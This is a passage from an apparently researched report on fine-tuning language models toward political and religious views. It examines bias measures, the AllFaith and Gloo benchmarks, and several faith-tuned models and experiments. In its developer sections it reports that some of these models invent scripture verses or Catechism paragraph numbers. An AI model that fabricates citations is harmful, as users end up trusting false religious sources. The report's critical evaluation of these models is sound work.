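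Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier research exaggerated the bias of ordinary chatbots. Their finding and Rozado's can both be true because his prompts pressed models to choose one of the permitted answers, and when a model didn't, he asked again, up to ten times. GPT-4 initially failed to choose in 33% of cases. A model can avoid political questions by default and still lean left when pressed to answer. The new test also has a weakness, since the researchers used their own tuned models to calibrate the scale. It can show that a model is closer to their right-leaning version than to their left-leaning one, but not how right-wing that version is by any outside standard.

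### What a shift on the Political Compass shows

A claim that a model "became right-wing" often rests on its Political Compass scores before and after training. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined what else could change those scores. They fine-tuned copies of four open-weight chat models, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families, on eight data sets, one political and one non-political for each of four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. They gave the test to the original and fine-tuned models with ten prompts and various settings, which produced 2,693 complete results.

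Fine-tuning changed the scores significantly in most cases, whether or not the text was political. Four models, four tasks and two axes gave 32 possible shifts for each kind of data. Based on the published percentages, 26 were significant after training on non-political text and 24 after training on political text. Kamal and colleagues found no significant effect of the type of data, and a similar questionnaire called 8 Values gave the same general result.

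A shift from the starting model's score is therefore weak evidence that the politics of the training data caused it, because training on neutral text would often produce a significant shift too. But the study doesn't show that one-sided training has no effect. Its political data sets contained a lot of political text but did not all favour one side, so there was no reason to expect them to push a model in a particular direction.

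Better evidence comes from training two copies of a model in the same way on opposing data. If one moves left and the other right, fine-tuning in general can't explain the difference. Rozado's models, PoliTune and the five-position models all pass this test. None of these projects included a copy trained on a similar amount of non-political text, which would show how much of each model's movement came from the political content. DepolarizingGPT comes closest to such a control, but its training text was also political.

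Kamal and colleagues take their result as a reason to doubt the questionnaires, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. But non-political training may actually change the opinions a model expresses, as happened when Bhatia and colleagues trained a Llama model on everyday instructions and it became more supportive of immigration. Both explanations could be partly true, and a questionnaire alone can't distinguish them.

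Kamal and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt also strongly affected economic scores. They cite earlier work by Paul Röttger and others in which models changed their answers after small rewordings or when they could answer freely. Röttger's team compared the test to a spinning arrow, but Rozado objects that the results are consistent. When he varied the wording at random, a model's scores typically varied by only about 8% between attempts. This is a good defence of scores averaged over many wordings, but not of studies that use only one. Rozado accepts that forcing models to choose from fixed answers is a more serious problem.

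Scores near the centre are especially hard to interpret. DepolarizingGPT scored there because it gave moderate answers. Base models also scored there, but their results were mostly indistinguishable from random guessing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests that the smallest models' central scores may similarly reflect a weak response to the questions instead of moderate views. Scores also depend on the questionnaire. The Nolan Test, a short political quiz, classified most of the 24 chat models Rozado tested as centrist, although nearly all his other tests put them on the left.

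Researchers still use the Political Compass because it takes few resources to run and makes large comparisons easy. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it on these grounds, but limits its conclusions to where models fall on the test. The earlier results also seem best read only as positions on the test.

### Measures that hold up better

Comparing a model's language with that of politicians avoids the questionnaire altogether. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), he identified 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, and 1,000 with the opposite pattern. "Gun violence" is an example of the first kind and "balanced budget" of the second. He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and calculated

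slant = D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of word frequencies differ and is zero when they are identical. A negative result means the model writes more like a Democrat.

Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' bias, an outside check that the Political Compass lacks when researchers apply it to models. Rozado's own models had looked symmetrical on questionnaires, but by this method LeftWingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, while RightWingGPT favoured Republican ones only slightly. Rozado suggests that LeftWingGPT may be more partisan, or that Republican phrases may be rarer in everyday English. The method is limited because a model can use a party's vocabulary while arguing against its policies.

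He also had a language model judge the slant of the policy recommendations and the sentiment towards 290 public figures. Both measures mostly matched the intended politics of the two models. Like the comparison with Congress, they also showed a mild left-leaning slant in base models, which the questionnaires had placed at the centre.

Forced choices are more informative when politicians make the same choices. The co-sponsorship exercise, for example, compared models with real members of Congress and showed that fine-tuning had made the progressive models less like real progressives. The exercise would have been more convincing if the researchers had hidden the sponsor's party.

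Human raters can catch contradictions that don't show up in a quiz score, such as the answer about inflation and unemployment, and they are also needed to check automated judges. Rozado read 119 chat-model answers himself and agreed with the automated judge on 93% of them. For 110 answers from base models, agreement fell to 56%, because many were incoherent. Fine-tuning can also make a model less coherent, so a judge that works well on the starting model needs checking again on the tuned one. The raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Rozado doesn't mention this precaution for his private demonstration of RightWingGPT.

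## A Reformed Protestant model and other models made by believers

Researchers made most of the politically tuned models to prove a point, whereas believers who fine-tune models generally want people to use them, whether to study the Bible, prepare a sermon or ask about Islamic practice. Their main complaint is that ordinary chatbots leave religion out. AI for the Church describes current models as rooted in secular values that often don't suit Christian organisations. *Meet BibleAI*, by the Bible app maker Rhema, argues that a church that cares about what a model was trained on and how it handles disputed passages eventually has to own the weights. Chatbots asked to recite scripture from memory also sometimes make up verses, which worries developers of both Christian and Muslim models.

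### The AllFaith Benchmark

In May 2026 the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) published the first results of its AllFaith Benchmark, which tests how language models treat religion. The consortium's researchers come from Baylor University (Baptist), Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish). The idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, according to Sinai and Synapses, which interviewed the consortium's academic lead, David Wingate. One of the church's apostles announced the project, the church-owned Deseret News (2026) reported.

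One test measures whether a model brings up religion at all. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models, without a system prompt, 150 questions on matters such as grief, marriage and addiction. None of the questions mentions religion. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (no religious content) to 4 (predominantly religious), with 1 for a passing mention. For the main results, the researchers counted only whether an answer mentioned religion at all, and 8.4% of answers did.

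The top score was very easy to get. CEFE-AI (2026) gives the example of a long answer about happiness that received it for referring to Buddhism. The consortium says it isn't trying to win converts or decide which religion is true, and the test doesn't reward any particular faith.

To find out what people expect, the researchers surveyed 1,125 American adults. On average, respondents said that an answer would "maybe" refer to religion. But the survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, who may know something of each other's beliefs, whereas a chatbot usually answers a stranger. The questions also included the age of the universe, where a purely scientific answer is easy to defend.

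The choice of questions makes the gap look larger. The researchers used language models to pick out questions from real chats that would be hard to answer well without religion or spirituality, and added others from the partner universities and religious sources. From this pool of 343, they kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots mention religion when people ask for advice. The correlation across all 343 questions is more informative. It was only 0.26, so models were not much more likely to mention religion where people expected it.

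The selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily on abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than on practical ones. But on the final 150 questions, the models scored higher on grief and happiness than on meaning and ethics. Keeping only the largest mismatches would have removed many abstract questions on which the models did mention religion.

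The other test, from *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), measures conversion bias. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues had a simulated user tell each model that they had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. The 14 groups, which include atheists and agnostics, make 182 ordered pairs (14 × 13). GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. Its scores agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers. The version that outside developers run has 1,456 pairs, eight for each of the original 182, probably because it varies the wording.

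Israelsen and colleagues don't object to a model that encourages every conversion, or to one that urges caution about all of them. They object to uneven treatment, which they measure as

asymmetry = (1/R) Σ |Jᵣ − Lᵣ|

R is the number of groups, Jᵣ is the average score when the user wants to join group r, and Lᵣ is the average when the user wants to leave it. If a model averages 5.5 for joining a group and 3.5 for leaving it, that group contributes 2 to the sum. If it averages 5.5 for both, the group contributes nothing.

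All 20 models they tested favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. Latter-day Saints, atheists and agnostics were "somewhat disfavored", according to National Catholic Reporter's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say*. Wingate suspects that developers corrected their models' early hostility to Jews and Muslims but didn't do the same for Jehovah's Witnesses, about whom there is a lot of negative writing online. He considers the uneven treatment indefensible. I think his colleagues' paper is right to be more careful, because religions differ in what they demand of members. For example, when GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant about becoming a Jehovah's Witness, it mentioned shunning, which is a real practice.

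Grok 4.20 was among the best models at mentioning religion, and its conversion advice was by far the most uneven. This is only one model, but developers who want a model to talk about faith more may find that it also takes sides more often.

### Gloo's Christian benchmark

Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches and other faith organisations, has documented a stronger version of the complaint. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. Language models acting as expert judges scored the answers from 0 to 100 by two standards, a general one of human flourishing and a Christian one. Scores were about 17 points lower overall by the Christian standard, and 31 points lower on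 faith and spirituality.

The scoring uses a geometric mean, so a high score in one area can't fully make up for a low one in another. Scores of 90 and 40, for instance, combine to 60, while their ordinary average is 65. A model also scores higher under the Christian standard if it brings in theology unprompted, for example by mentioning stewardship in an answer about money.

The researchers call the models' usual approach "Procedural Secularism". It avoids theological commitments, puts individual choice first and relies on the language of therapy. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Skytland and Llewellyn write that models tend to present forgiveness, for example, as a way of coping instead of a moral duty. They add that the models were accurate enough on the facts about Christianity but didn't reason from them.

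A drop of this kind is almost guaranteed, because answers written for a general audience will lose points when the judge grades them on Christian reasoning. They would presumably lose points by an Islamic or a humanist standard too. The result measures how far the models' default answers are from one tradition, which is useful to a church choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the answers are bad. Gloo has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells to the organisations that would want an alternative.

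### OpenScriptura's Reformed model

OpenScriptura is an open-source project that fine-tunes models on Protestant theology. It cites the AllFaith results as its reason for existing. Its first model, *Qwen3-8B Reformed PT-BR v0.1* (2026), came out on 16 June 2026 for users in Brazil. The model follows the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that goes back to John Calvin and includes Presbyterian churches. It is unusually well documented because the project tested it on the AllFaith benchmark. OpenScriptura also plans Lutheran, Anglican, Baptist and other versions.

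The starting model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. OpenScriptura trained it by SFT on 3,024 examples in Portuguese. About 840 came from confessions and catechisms, which are formal statements of a church's doctrine, the catechisms already in question-and-answer form. Another 2,129 came from sermons and theological texts that a language model had annotated. Pastors reviewed only the remaining 60 or so. (The published counts for the three groups add up to four more than the stated total.)

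The developers tried two adapter ranks and two learning rates before choosing a LoRA adapter of rank 64. They rented a consumer graphics card for the trials and a data-centre processor for the final run, and put the cost at $11 to $16 per model. That range presumably leaves out the time people spent collecting and reviewing the examples.

OpenScriptura tested the model before and after training, both times without a system prompt, so the differences come from the weights.

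| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Reformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Religious representation in Portuguese (0 to 4) | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Answers in Portuguese that mention religion | 6.7% | 20.8% |
| Religious representation in English (0 to 4) | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Answers in English that mention religion | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Answers showing some conversion bias | 20% | about 64% |

The rise in Portuguese is large, but the model still mentioned religion in only about one answer in five, short of OpenScriptura's target of more than 60%. Training had a bigger effect on how religious those answers were. Their average score, calculated by dividing the overall average by the share of answers that mention religion, rose from about 1.2, roughly a passing mention, to 3.0, which on the consortium's scale means a balance of religious and other material. Users therefore mostly got secular answers, and occasionally one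 with substantial religious content. Wingate and colleagues had instead wanted a model that recognises when religion is relevant and offers it as one option.

In English, the rise in representation was not statistically significant, and only one more answer out of 150 mentioned religion. The training examples were all in Portuguese, so everyday questions in English may have been too different from them to bring out what the model had learned. The shift in average conversion scores was significant even in English, perhaps because those prompts name religions directly.

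OpenScriptura counts the increase in conversion bias as a success, although the consortium designed the test to expose a flaw. A church that believes its doctrine is true has no reason to want a model that is neutral about members leaving. OpenScriptura's figure also differs from the asymmetry that Israelsen and colleagues measured, because it appears to count every answer that departs from neutral. A model that warmly encouraged all conversions would score 100% on OpenScriptura's measure but could have an asymmetry of zero.

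These scores aren't comparable with the consortium's own. OpenScriptura used a DeepSeek model as the judge for its baseline, while the consortium's papers name Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for representation and GPT-5.4 for conversion, although OpenScriptura says that CEFE-AI doesn't publish which judge it uses. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-8B is sounder, because OpenScriptura tested both the same way.

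However, the model was tested without the system prompt that OpenScriptura tells users always to include. That prompt contains the confessional standards, and OpenScriptura warns that the model's behaviour is unreliable without it. OpenScriptura gives no scores for the original Qwen3-8B with the same prompt, which would help show how much the fine-tuning adds to the effect of the prompt alone.

### Which conversions did the training encourage?

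OpenScriptura also published average scores for joining particular groups, based on the English prompts. It counts a score below 4 as encouragement to join and a score above 4 as discouragement.

| Group the user wants to join | Qwen3-8B | Reformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saints | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Catholics | 3.88 | 2.95 |
| Bahá'ís | 3.67 | 2.88 |
| Sikhs | 3.62 | 3.10 |

On this reading, training on Calvinist doctrine made the model's answers much more favorable to people becoming Latter-day Saints or Catholics. No Reformed confession encourages this, and the original text of the Westminster Confession, one of the standards OpenScriptura lists for the tradition, calls the Pope the Antichrist.

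But OpenScriptura may be reading the scale backwards. In the rubric that Israelsen and colleagues published, low scores mean discouragement, and OpenScriptura says it used the consortium's scoring prompt word for word. If that prompt uses the published scale, the model had become much more discouraging about joining the Latter-day Saints or the Catholic Church. That would be unsurprising, since a strict Reformed minister might respond the same way.

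The other results fit OpenScriptura's reading better. It says the trained model now discourages people from becoming atheists, agnostics or Jehovah's Witnesses, presumably because those scores are above 4. On the published scale, the same scores would mean that training on sermons had led the model to recommend atheism. The scores before training also support OpenScriptura's reading. Apart from Anthropic's, all the models that Israelsen and colleagues tested encouraged conversions on average, and they favoured Sikhs and Bahá'ís. Qwen3-8B's starting scores fit that pattern if low scores mean encouragement, although it should then have been more favourable to Catholics. OpenScriptura's reading seems more likely, but the evidence is thin. Because the weights are public, anyone could settle the question by running a few dozen of the prompts and reading the answers.

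If OpenScriptura is right about the scale, its training was meant to teach a doctrine but partly taught general religiosity. SFT makes answers like the training examples more probable, but it doesn't give the model a rule about which churches are sound. An example that explains grace or God's calling also teaches an earnest way of talking about faith. When a user says they feel drawn to the Latter-day Saints, the model may respond in that earnest tone, which a judge will score as encouragement. To prevent this, the training data would need examples in which someone is considering a rival church and the answer explains why not to join. Preference pairs that rank a Reformed answer above a Catholic or Latter-day Saint one would target the difference more directly, but OpenScriptura used SFT alone.

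General religiosity can't be the whole explanation. The average score across all 14 groups fell by only 0.195, while the scores for the four groups in the table fell by a total of 3.77. If each group has the same number of prompts, the scores for the other ten must have risen by about 0.1 on average. So the model didn't become more favorable to every conversion, and Jehovah's Witnesses, who are religious, were among the groups whose scores fell.

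A single score also can't record everything a Reformed answer might contain. If an atheist says they want to become a Catholic, a Calvinist might welcome the turn to God and then recommend a different church, and the judge has to give both parts one score. A better way to separate doctrine from religiosity is to train copies of one model on different faiths and compare them, as some researchers have done.

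If OpenScriptura is wrong about the scale, the same figures suggest that a few thousand examples were enough to teach the model to apply a doctrine to cases it hadn't seen. Either way, the share of answers that took a side rose from 20% to about 64%.

### What other developers put in the weights

OpenScriptura's developers say that fine-tuning shapes the form of a model's answers, not their facts. They tell users to check every Bible reference, date and quotation, and suggest that anyone who builds a service on the model should add a retrieval system, which looks up the text and gives it to the model at run time. The Catholic adapter *scholastic llm sft v2*, built for Qwen2.5-7B and trained partly on the Catechism of the Catholic Church, shows why such checks are needed. Its developer warns that it confidently cites made-up paragraph numbers that look just like real ones.

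Other religious developers have divided the work between weights, prompts and retrieval in different ways.

| Model | Starting model | Training data | Reported cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BibleAI | Gemma 4 E4B | Christian texts, 15,289 examples and 967 preference pairs | None given |
| ChristianGPT, from AI for the Church | Llama-2-chat-7B | 30,000 questions and answers | None given |
| Alif-1.0 | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,042 questions and answers | About three hours on free graphics processors |
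| Muslim-6B | Karnak-6B, derived from Qwen3-4B | 316 examples | One older gaming graphics card |

BibleAI had the most elaborate training. Its makers put a small Google model through continued pretraining on Christian texts, then SFT, then DPO. According to Rhema, DPO shaped the model's conversational behavior more than any other stage, although it used fewer than a thousand preference pairs. The team spent most of its effort on stopping the model from inventing verses and quotations. Even so, Avertry's *BibleAI* supplies the weights with a system prompt that also forbids fabricating verses and limits the model to questions about the Bible and Christianity.

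BibleAI missed its target in a different way from OpenScriptura's model. Rhema Bible says it presents Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox positions without picking a side, but admits that it leans towards Reformed readings in places. Rhema doesn't explain why, but one likely cause is that the Christian texts or the human rankings contained more Reformed material than it realised. Rhema's own app doesn't use BibleAI, because closed commercial models still give better results.

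AI for the Church trained a general Christian model and then trained denominational versions on top of it, leaving doctrine to those versions. It also published software that lets a church train its own version of Llama 2 by supplying a spreadsheet of questions and answers. The quality of the resulting model depends heavily on the spreadsheet, and the software doesn't check doctrine.

The two Islamic models take nearly opposite approaches to scripture. ImanVibes trained *Alif-1.0* on examples containing verses of the Quran, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) cited by collection and number, and passages from classical historians. The model is very small, at 2 billion parameters, and has to reproduce these texts without looking them up. ImanVibes says the model never fabricates verses or hadith, but publishes no test of this and warns in a disclaimer that answers may be inaccurate.

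NightPrince's *Muslim-6B* describes a voice assistant designed on the assumption that the model would get scripture wrong if it relied on memory. Its adapter learned only behaviour, such as staying on topic, being cautious about religious rulings and calling a search tool for verses and hadith. In a test with 18 prompts, the starting model used a tool in 2 of the 8 cases that needed one, and the fine-tuned model did so in all 8. The starting model had also recited a garbled version of the Throne Verse, one of the best-known passages in the Quran.

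Retrieval didn't remove all the errors. In 2 of 9 prompts about scripture, the model looked up the wrong passage, once chapter 34 instead of chapter 12, the chapter named after Joseph. A user would then get a genuine verse presented as a different one, which may be harder to notice than a garbled verse. On a question about a religious ruling, the model still opened with what the developer calls a fairly hardline statement before softening it. With so few prompts, these results are only a rough guide, but they are more specific than anything ImanVibes offers.

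None of these developers reports testing a model with harmful requests, or running a general benchmark such as MMLU before and after training. OpenScriptura measured only values, though in detail. NightPrince tested the behaviours the adapter was meant to teach. These include declining to write code, but not refusing to help with a crime. ImanVibes has a list headed "Built-in Safety", with entries on extremism and respect for other faiths, but gives no results. Some other faith models are built to refuse less than their starting models.

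The missing tests matter most for models that give personal advice. Rhema Bible says that BibleAI doesn't try to be a counsellor. *Reformed Christian Bible Expert*, another Calvinist model, is built on an instruction-trained version of Mistral Nemo. Its developer advertises that it can play the part of a pastor in counselling, and some of the people who use it that way may be in serious distress.

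## Experiments that train one model on different faiths

Training copies of one model on different faiths can show whether they learn particular doctrines or a more general religious manner, as OpenScriptura's model may have done. If all the copies change in the same way, the cause is probably something their training texts share, such as a devout tone. If each copy instead moves towards the teachings of its own faith, it has probably learned some of them. Of three relevant experiments from 2026, one trained a model on texts from five religions, another rewarded a model for reasoning like a Christian, and the third used only statements about believers' daily habits.

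### Five religions and 17 moral questions

*Six Llamas* (2026) compares six versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One is the original, and the researchers trained each of the other five on Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu or Buddhist texts. All six answered the same 17 ethical prompts at several sampling temperatures.

The temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives a token the score z, the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the next word must be "yes" or "no", and "yes" scores one unit higher. The model then chooses "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. Asking the same question at several temperatures helps distinguish a firm verdict from one that could easily have gone the other way.

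The prompts are probably the 17 listed in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has some of the same authors. Some are classic dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or whether a man may steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Others ask for a position on abortion, immigration or taxing the wealthy. The rest are about ethics itself, including one that asks the model to describe how it reasons.

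Whether a version has taken on a morality or only a vocabulary depends on which parts of its answers change. The request to describe its reasoning is a weak test, because a Buddhist version could write about compassion and suffering while making the same decisions. A better test is the Ultimatum Game, in which the model proposes how to split $100 with a second player, who in the usual rules can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. If the Muslim version wrote about charity and the Jewish version about justice, but both offered $50, the training would have changed the explanation and not the decision. Ranking care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity is also a useful test. A version that had absorbed a tradition's purity laws might rank purity higher, however it explained the ranking.

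Agreement between the versions is harder to interpret. All five religions condemn murder and praise generosity, so matching answers could mean that each version had learned its tradition's morality, or that fine-tuning had added nothing to the original Llama. Questions about abortion are more informative because the teachings differ. Catholic doctrine forbids it, while Jewish law generally requires it when the mother's life is at stake. Even then, the answers would depend heavily on which Christian or Jewish texts the researchers had chosen.

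Comparing the five versions with each other helps rule out a general effect of fine-tuning, as it did for the political models trained in opposite directions. But the religious texts also differ in length, age and style of translation, and none of the six models was trained on similar secular writing. The test has only 17 prompts, so one changed verdict affects 6% of it.

The original model's verdicts vary across variants of the trolley problem. Dasdan and colleagues gave the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B 31 variants, all with five lives against one. Fifteen changed the way of diverting the trolley, and 16 changed who was on the tracks, for example by making the five people share the model's faith. The model recommended intervening in 19 cases and not intervening in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. The team kept one answer per variant, so chance may explain some of the variation.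 If a religious version of the model differed from the original on a single trolley question, that would therefore be weak evidence that the religious training had an effect.

Wording may also affect the verdicts themselves. Dasdan and colleagues recorded which of the model's neurons, the small units in its network, were unusually active on each prompt. Only about 5% of these had descriptions related to ethics, while some of the most prominent groups matched the prompt's setting, such as its machinery. The team suggests that incidental vocabulary could change a model's verdict even when the moral content stays the same, but they haven't tested this by altering the neurons' activity. If they are right, religious training could change a decision merely by filling the model's reasoning with religious terms. A simple check would be to give each version the same dilemma in plain and in religious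 language, since a model with a settled morality should reach the same verdict both times.

### Learning the style of a tradition

Vocabulary is easy to teach. pleyva2004, the developer of the Catholic adapter that invents Catechism references, trained it on 377 questions and answers written by Anthropic's Claude in the manner of Thomas Aquinas and Augustine. On ten new philosophical questions, its score for style and structure rose from 19 to 64 out of 120. An earlier version, trained on only 83 examples, reached 68.

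The score comes from an automatic search for keywords and patterns. References to numbered paragraphs of the Catechism contributed 18 of the 45 points gained, and invented references count as much as real ones. A model can therefore score as much more Catholic while giving false accounts of Catholic teaching.

An older experiment, reported in *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether training on scripture had a benefit beyond style. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five scriptures, then asked each copy to identify hate speech against religious groups. The table gives F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged texts that are hateful and recall R is the share of hateful texts that the model flags.

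| Training text | All groups | Christians | Jews | Muslims | Buddhists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 34.4 |
| Bible | 62.4 | 43.7 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Tanakh (Hebrew Bible) | 59.9 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 36.3 |
| Quran | 56.9 | 38.3 | 58.3 | 56.3 | 36.1 |
| Pali Canon (Buddhist) | 54.4 | 38.0 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 36.4 |
| Vedas (Hindu) | 67.1 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 41.7 |

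Every scripture improved the overall score, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the texts' spiritual content. But the results don't suggest that training a copy on a religion's scripture made it especially sensitive to attacks on that religion. The Bible helped more than the Quran with hate speech against Muslims, and more than the Pali Canon with hate speech against Buddhists. The Tanakh helped most with hate speech against Christians.

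The scores may have risen for reasons unrelated to the content of scripture. GPT-2 only continues text, so the researchers showed it four worked examples and used a second model to sort its replies into "hate speech", "no hate speech" and "unclear". Any extra training could have raised the scores if it led to fewer unclear replies or made the model more likely to call texts hateful. If half the texts in a test are hateful, a model that flags all of them gets an F1 score of 67. Training another copy on cookery books or old novels would have helped to rule this out, but the researchers tried only scripture.

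### Reinforcement learning from Christian feedback

A developer can let a model write its own answers and reward the more religious ones, instead of giving it religious texts to imitate. Rusnak and Seals proposed training of this kind, based on Christian virtue ethics, in *EudAImonia* (2024). Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence (ICMI), carried out a version of it there and described it in *Reinforcement Learning from Christian Feedback* (2026).

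Hwang thinks Christianity may steer a model effectively because the model has already been trained on so much text about it. Bill Drexel, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, reports Hwang's estimate that leading models were trained on about 15 English Wikipedias' worth of Christian thought. In an interview, *Tim Hwang on The Pope's Encyclical, Aquinas on AI Cognition, VirtueBench* (2026), Hwang said that simply putting psalms in the prompt improved models' choices in moral dilemmas. His interviewer objected that Enlightenment liberalism is surely better represented in the training data. Hwang replied that each side should bring its best methods and see which scores higher.

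The test is VirtueBench, ICMI's own benchmark. It covers the four cardinal virtues of prudence, justice, courage and temperance, and each scenario includes a temptation to choose the less virtuous option. Accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the more virtuous one.

Hwang trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. In each run, the model wrote four answers to each of 150 prompts at a temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the reasoning in each answer from 0 to 5 on a single question, and Hwang tried three different questions. The one he calls Abstract was whether the reasoning reflected the moral depth of Christian tradition. Persona was whether it reflected how a devout Christian would think, and Exemplar was whether it showed the *imitatio Christi*, the imitation of Christ.

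Each answer's advantage, A, is its score minus the average score of the four answers to the same prompt, as in the training of Olmo 3. Standard GRPO also divides by their standard deviation. When all four answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can easily happen because each score is one of only six whole numbers.

Training then adjusts the adapter to raise, for the tokens in these answers,

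min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)A) − 0.05(r − 1 − log r)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% brings no further reward. In the last term, r is the token's probability under the original Qwen divided by its probability under the current model. The term is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge, which discourages drift into strange text that the judge happens to score highly. Hwang's program went through the 600 answers four times, and he then tested the result at a temperature of 0 on 450 scenarios that the model hadn't trained on.

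He repeated the whole procedure five times for each question.

| Judge's question | Average gain in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Lowest and highest run | Runs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 4.52 | ±0.42 | 4.03 to 4.94 | 5 of 5 |
| Persona | 3.50 | ±2.02 | 0.85 to 5.27 | 4 of 5 |
| Exemplar | 3.48 | ±4.55 | −2.00 to 7.75 | 3 of 5 |

A gain of 4.5 points is about 20 more scenarios out of 450. To check each run, Hwang used McNemar's test, which counts only the scenarios where one of the trained and untrained models is right and the other is wrong. If training corrects b answers and spoils c, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). For example, with 30 corrected and 10 spoiled, the statistic is 10, and a value that large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries.

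This test can't be used to predict the result of another run. One Exemplar adapter improved by 7.75 points, with less than a one-in-a-million probability that the result was due to chance, while another, trained in the same way, got 2 points worse. The interval across the five runs is a better guide, and for Exemplar it includes zero. A developer who trained only once with that question could have reported either a large gain or a loss. The Persona result is positive but imprecise. Its lowest result came from a run that Hwang had restarted after correcting an inconsistency in the wording, and without that run the average would be 4.16.

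Abstract is the strongest result, and it suggests that more than vocabulary changed. Claude graded the reasoning, yet the model's choices improved in all five runs. Claude probably also rates reasoning as more Christian when it argues for the virtuous option, so the reward may have influenced the choices indirectly. But the reasoning can become more Christian by Claude's rating without the choices improving. In the Exemplar run that lost 2 points of accuracy, a drop too small to be significant, Claude's score still rose by about 0.25, close to the average for that question.

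ICMI trained none of its 15 released adapters with a secular question, and its published comparison is with the untrained model, so the gains can't be credited to Christianity. A secular question such as "Does this reasoning show good moral judgment?" might have worked just as well. Claude has had its own ethical training and may prefer the same careful answers however the question is worded. Training on 150 prompts might also help by itself. The cardinal virtues aren't evidence of a Christian effect either, because Plato discussed all four of them centuries before Christian theologians adopted them.

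In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) tested safety rules written as a creed against a matched version without the identity language, which did at least as well. Hwang told his interviewer that he was looking for results "at par or better than a secular result", so he needs a similar control. The missing control would take five more runs with the same prompts and judge. ICMI has published the code and used six consumer graphics cards, so another laboratory could do this without much expense.

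### Learning a religion from its habits

Atakan Tekparmak's *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters* tests whether teaching a model what a devout person does also changes what the model values. Tekparmak fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5-4B, each on about 90 first-person statements about matters such as diet, dress, prayer times and money. The statements never named a religion or expressed a value. The method follows work by Betley, Cocola and Evans on facts that imply an identity.

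Six versions of the model each had the habits of a particular kind of believer: a Roman Catholic, an Orthodox Jew, a Sunni Muslim, a lay Buddhist, a Vaishnava-leaning Hindu or an observant Khalsa Sikh. A seventh combined the traditions. Tekparmak trained each version three times, along with two controls, one trained on secular habits and the other on shuffled statements.

In six of the seven religious versions, the model stopped describing itself as an AI. When asked open questions about its view of the world, it answered as a particular human believer, although neither the questions nor the ninety training statements named a religion. The model must have drawn on what it learned in pretraining, where descriptions of a kosher kitchen or a turban usually appear near the name of the religion.

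Their effect on moral judgment was much smaller. Tekparmak's largest reported changes were rises of 0.050 for the Jewish version and 0.042 for the Muslim one on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. If these are changes in accuracy, they amount to 5 and 4.2 percentage points. The direction was the same in all three runs, but Tekparmak doesn't consider the result statistically robust and recommends at least five runs. He also warns that the model has fewer than the roughly 8 billion parameters at which the earlier work replicates.

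The commonsense questions have one answer key for everyone, so even a robust rise in the score would mean only that the model agrees more with ordinary judgments about right and wrong. It wouldn't show that the model had adopted Jewish or Islamic positions where those differ from common opinion. Questions about lending at interest or working on the Sabbath would test that better.

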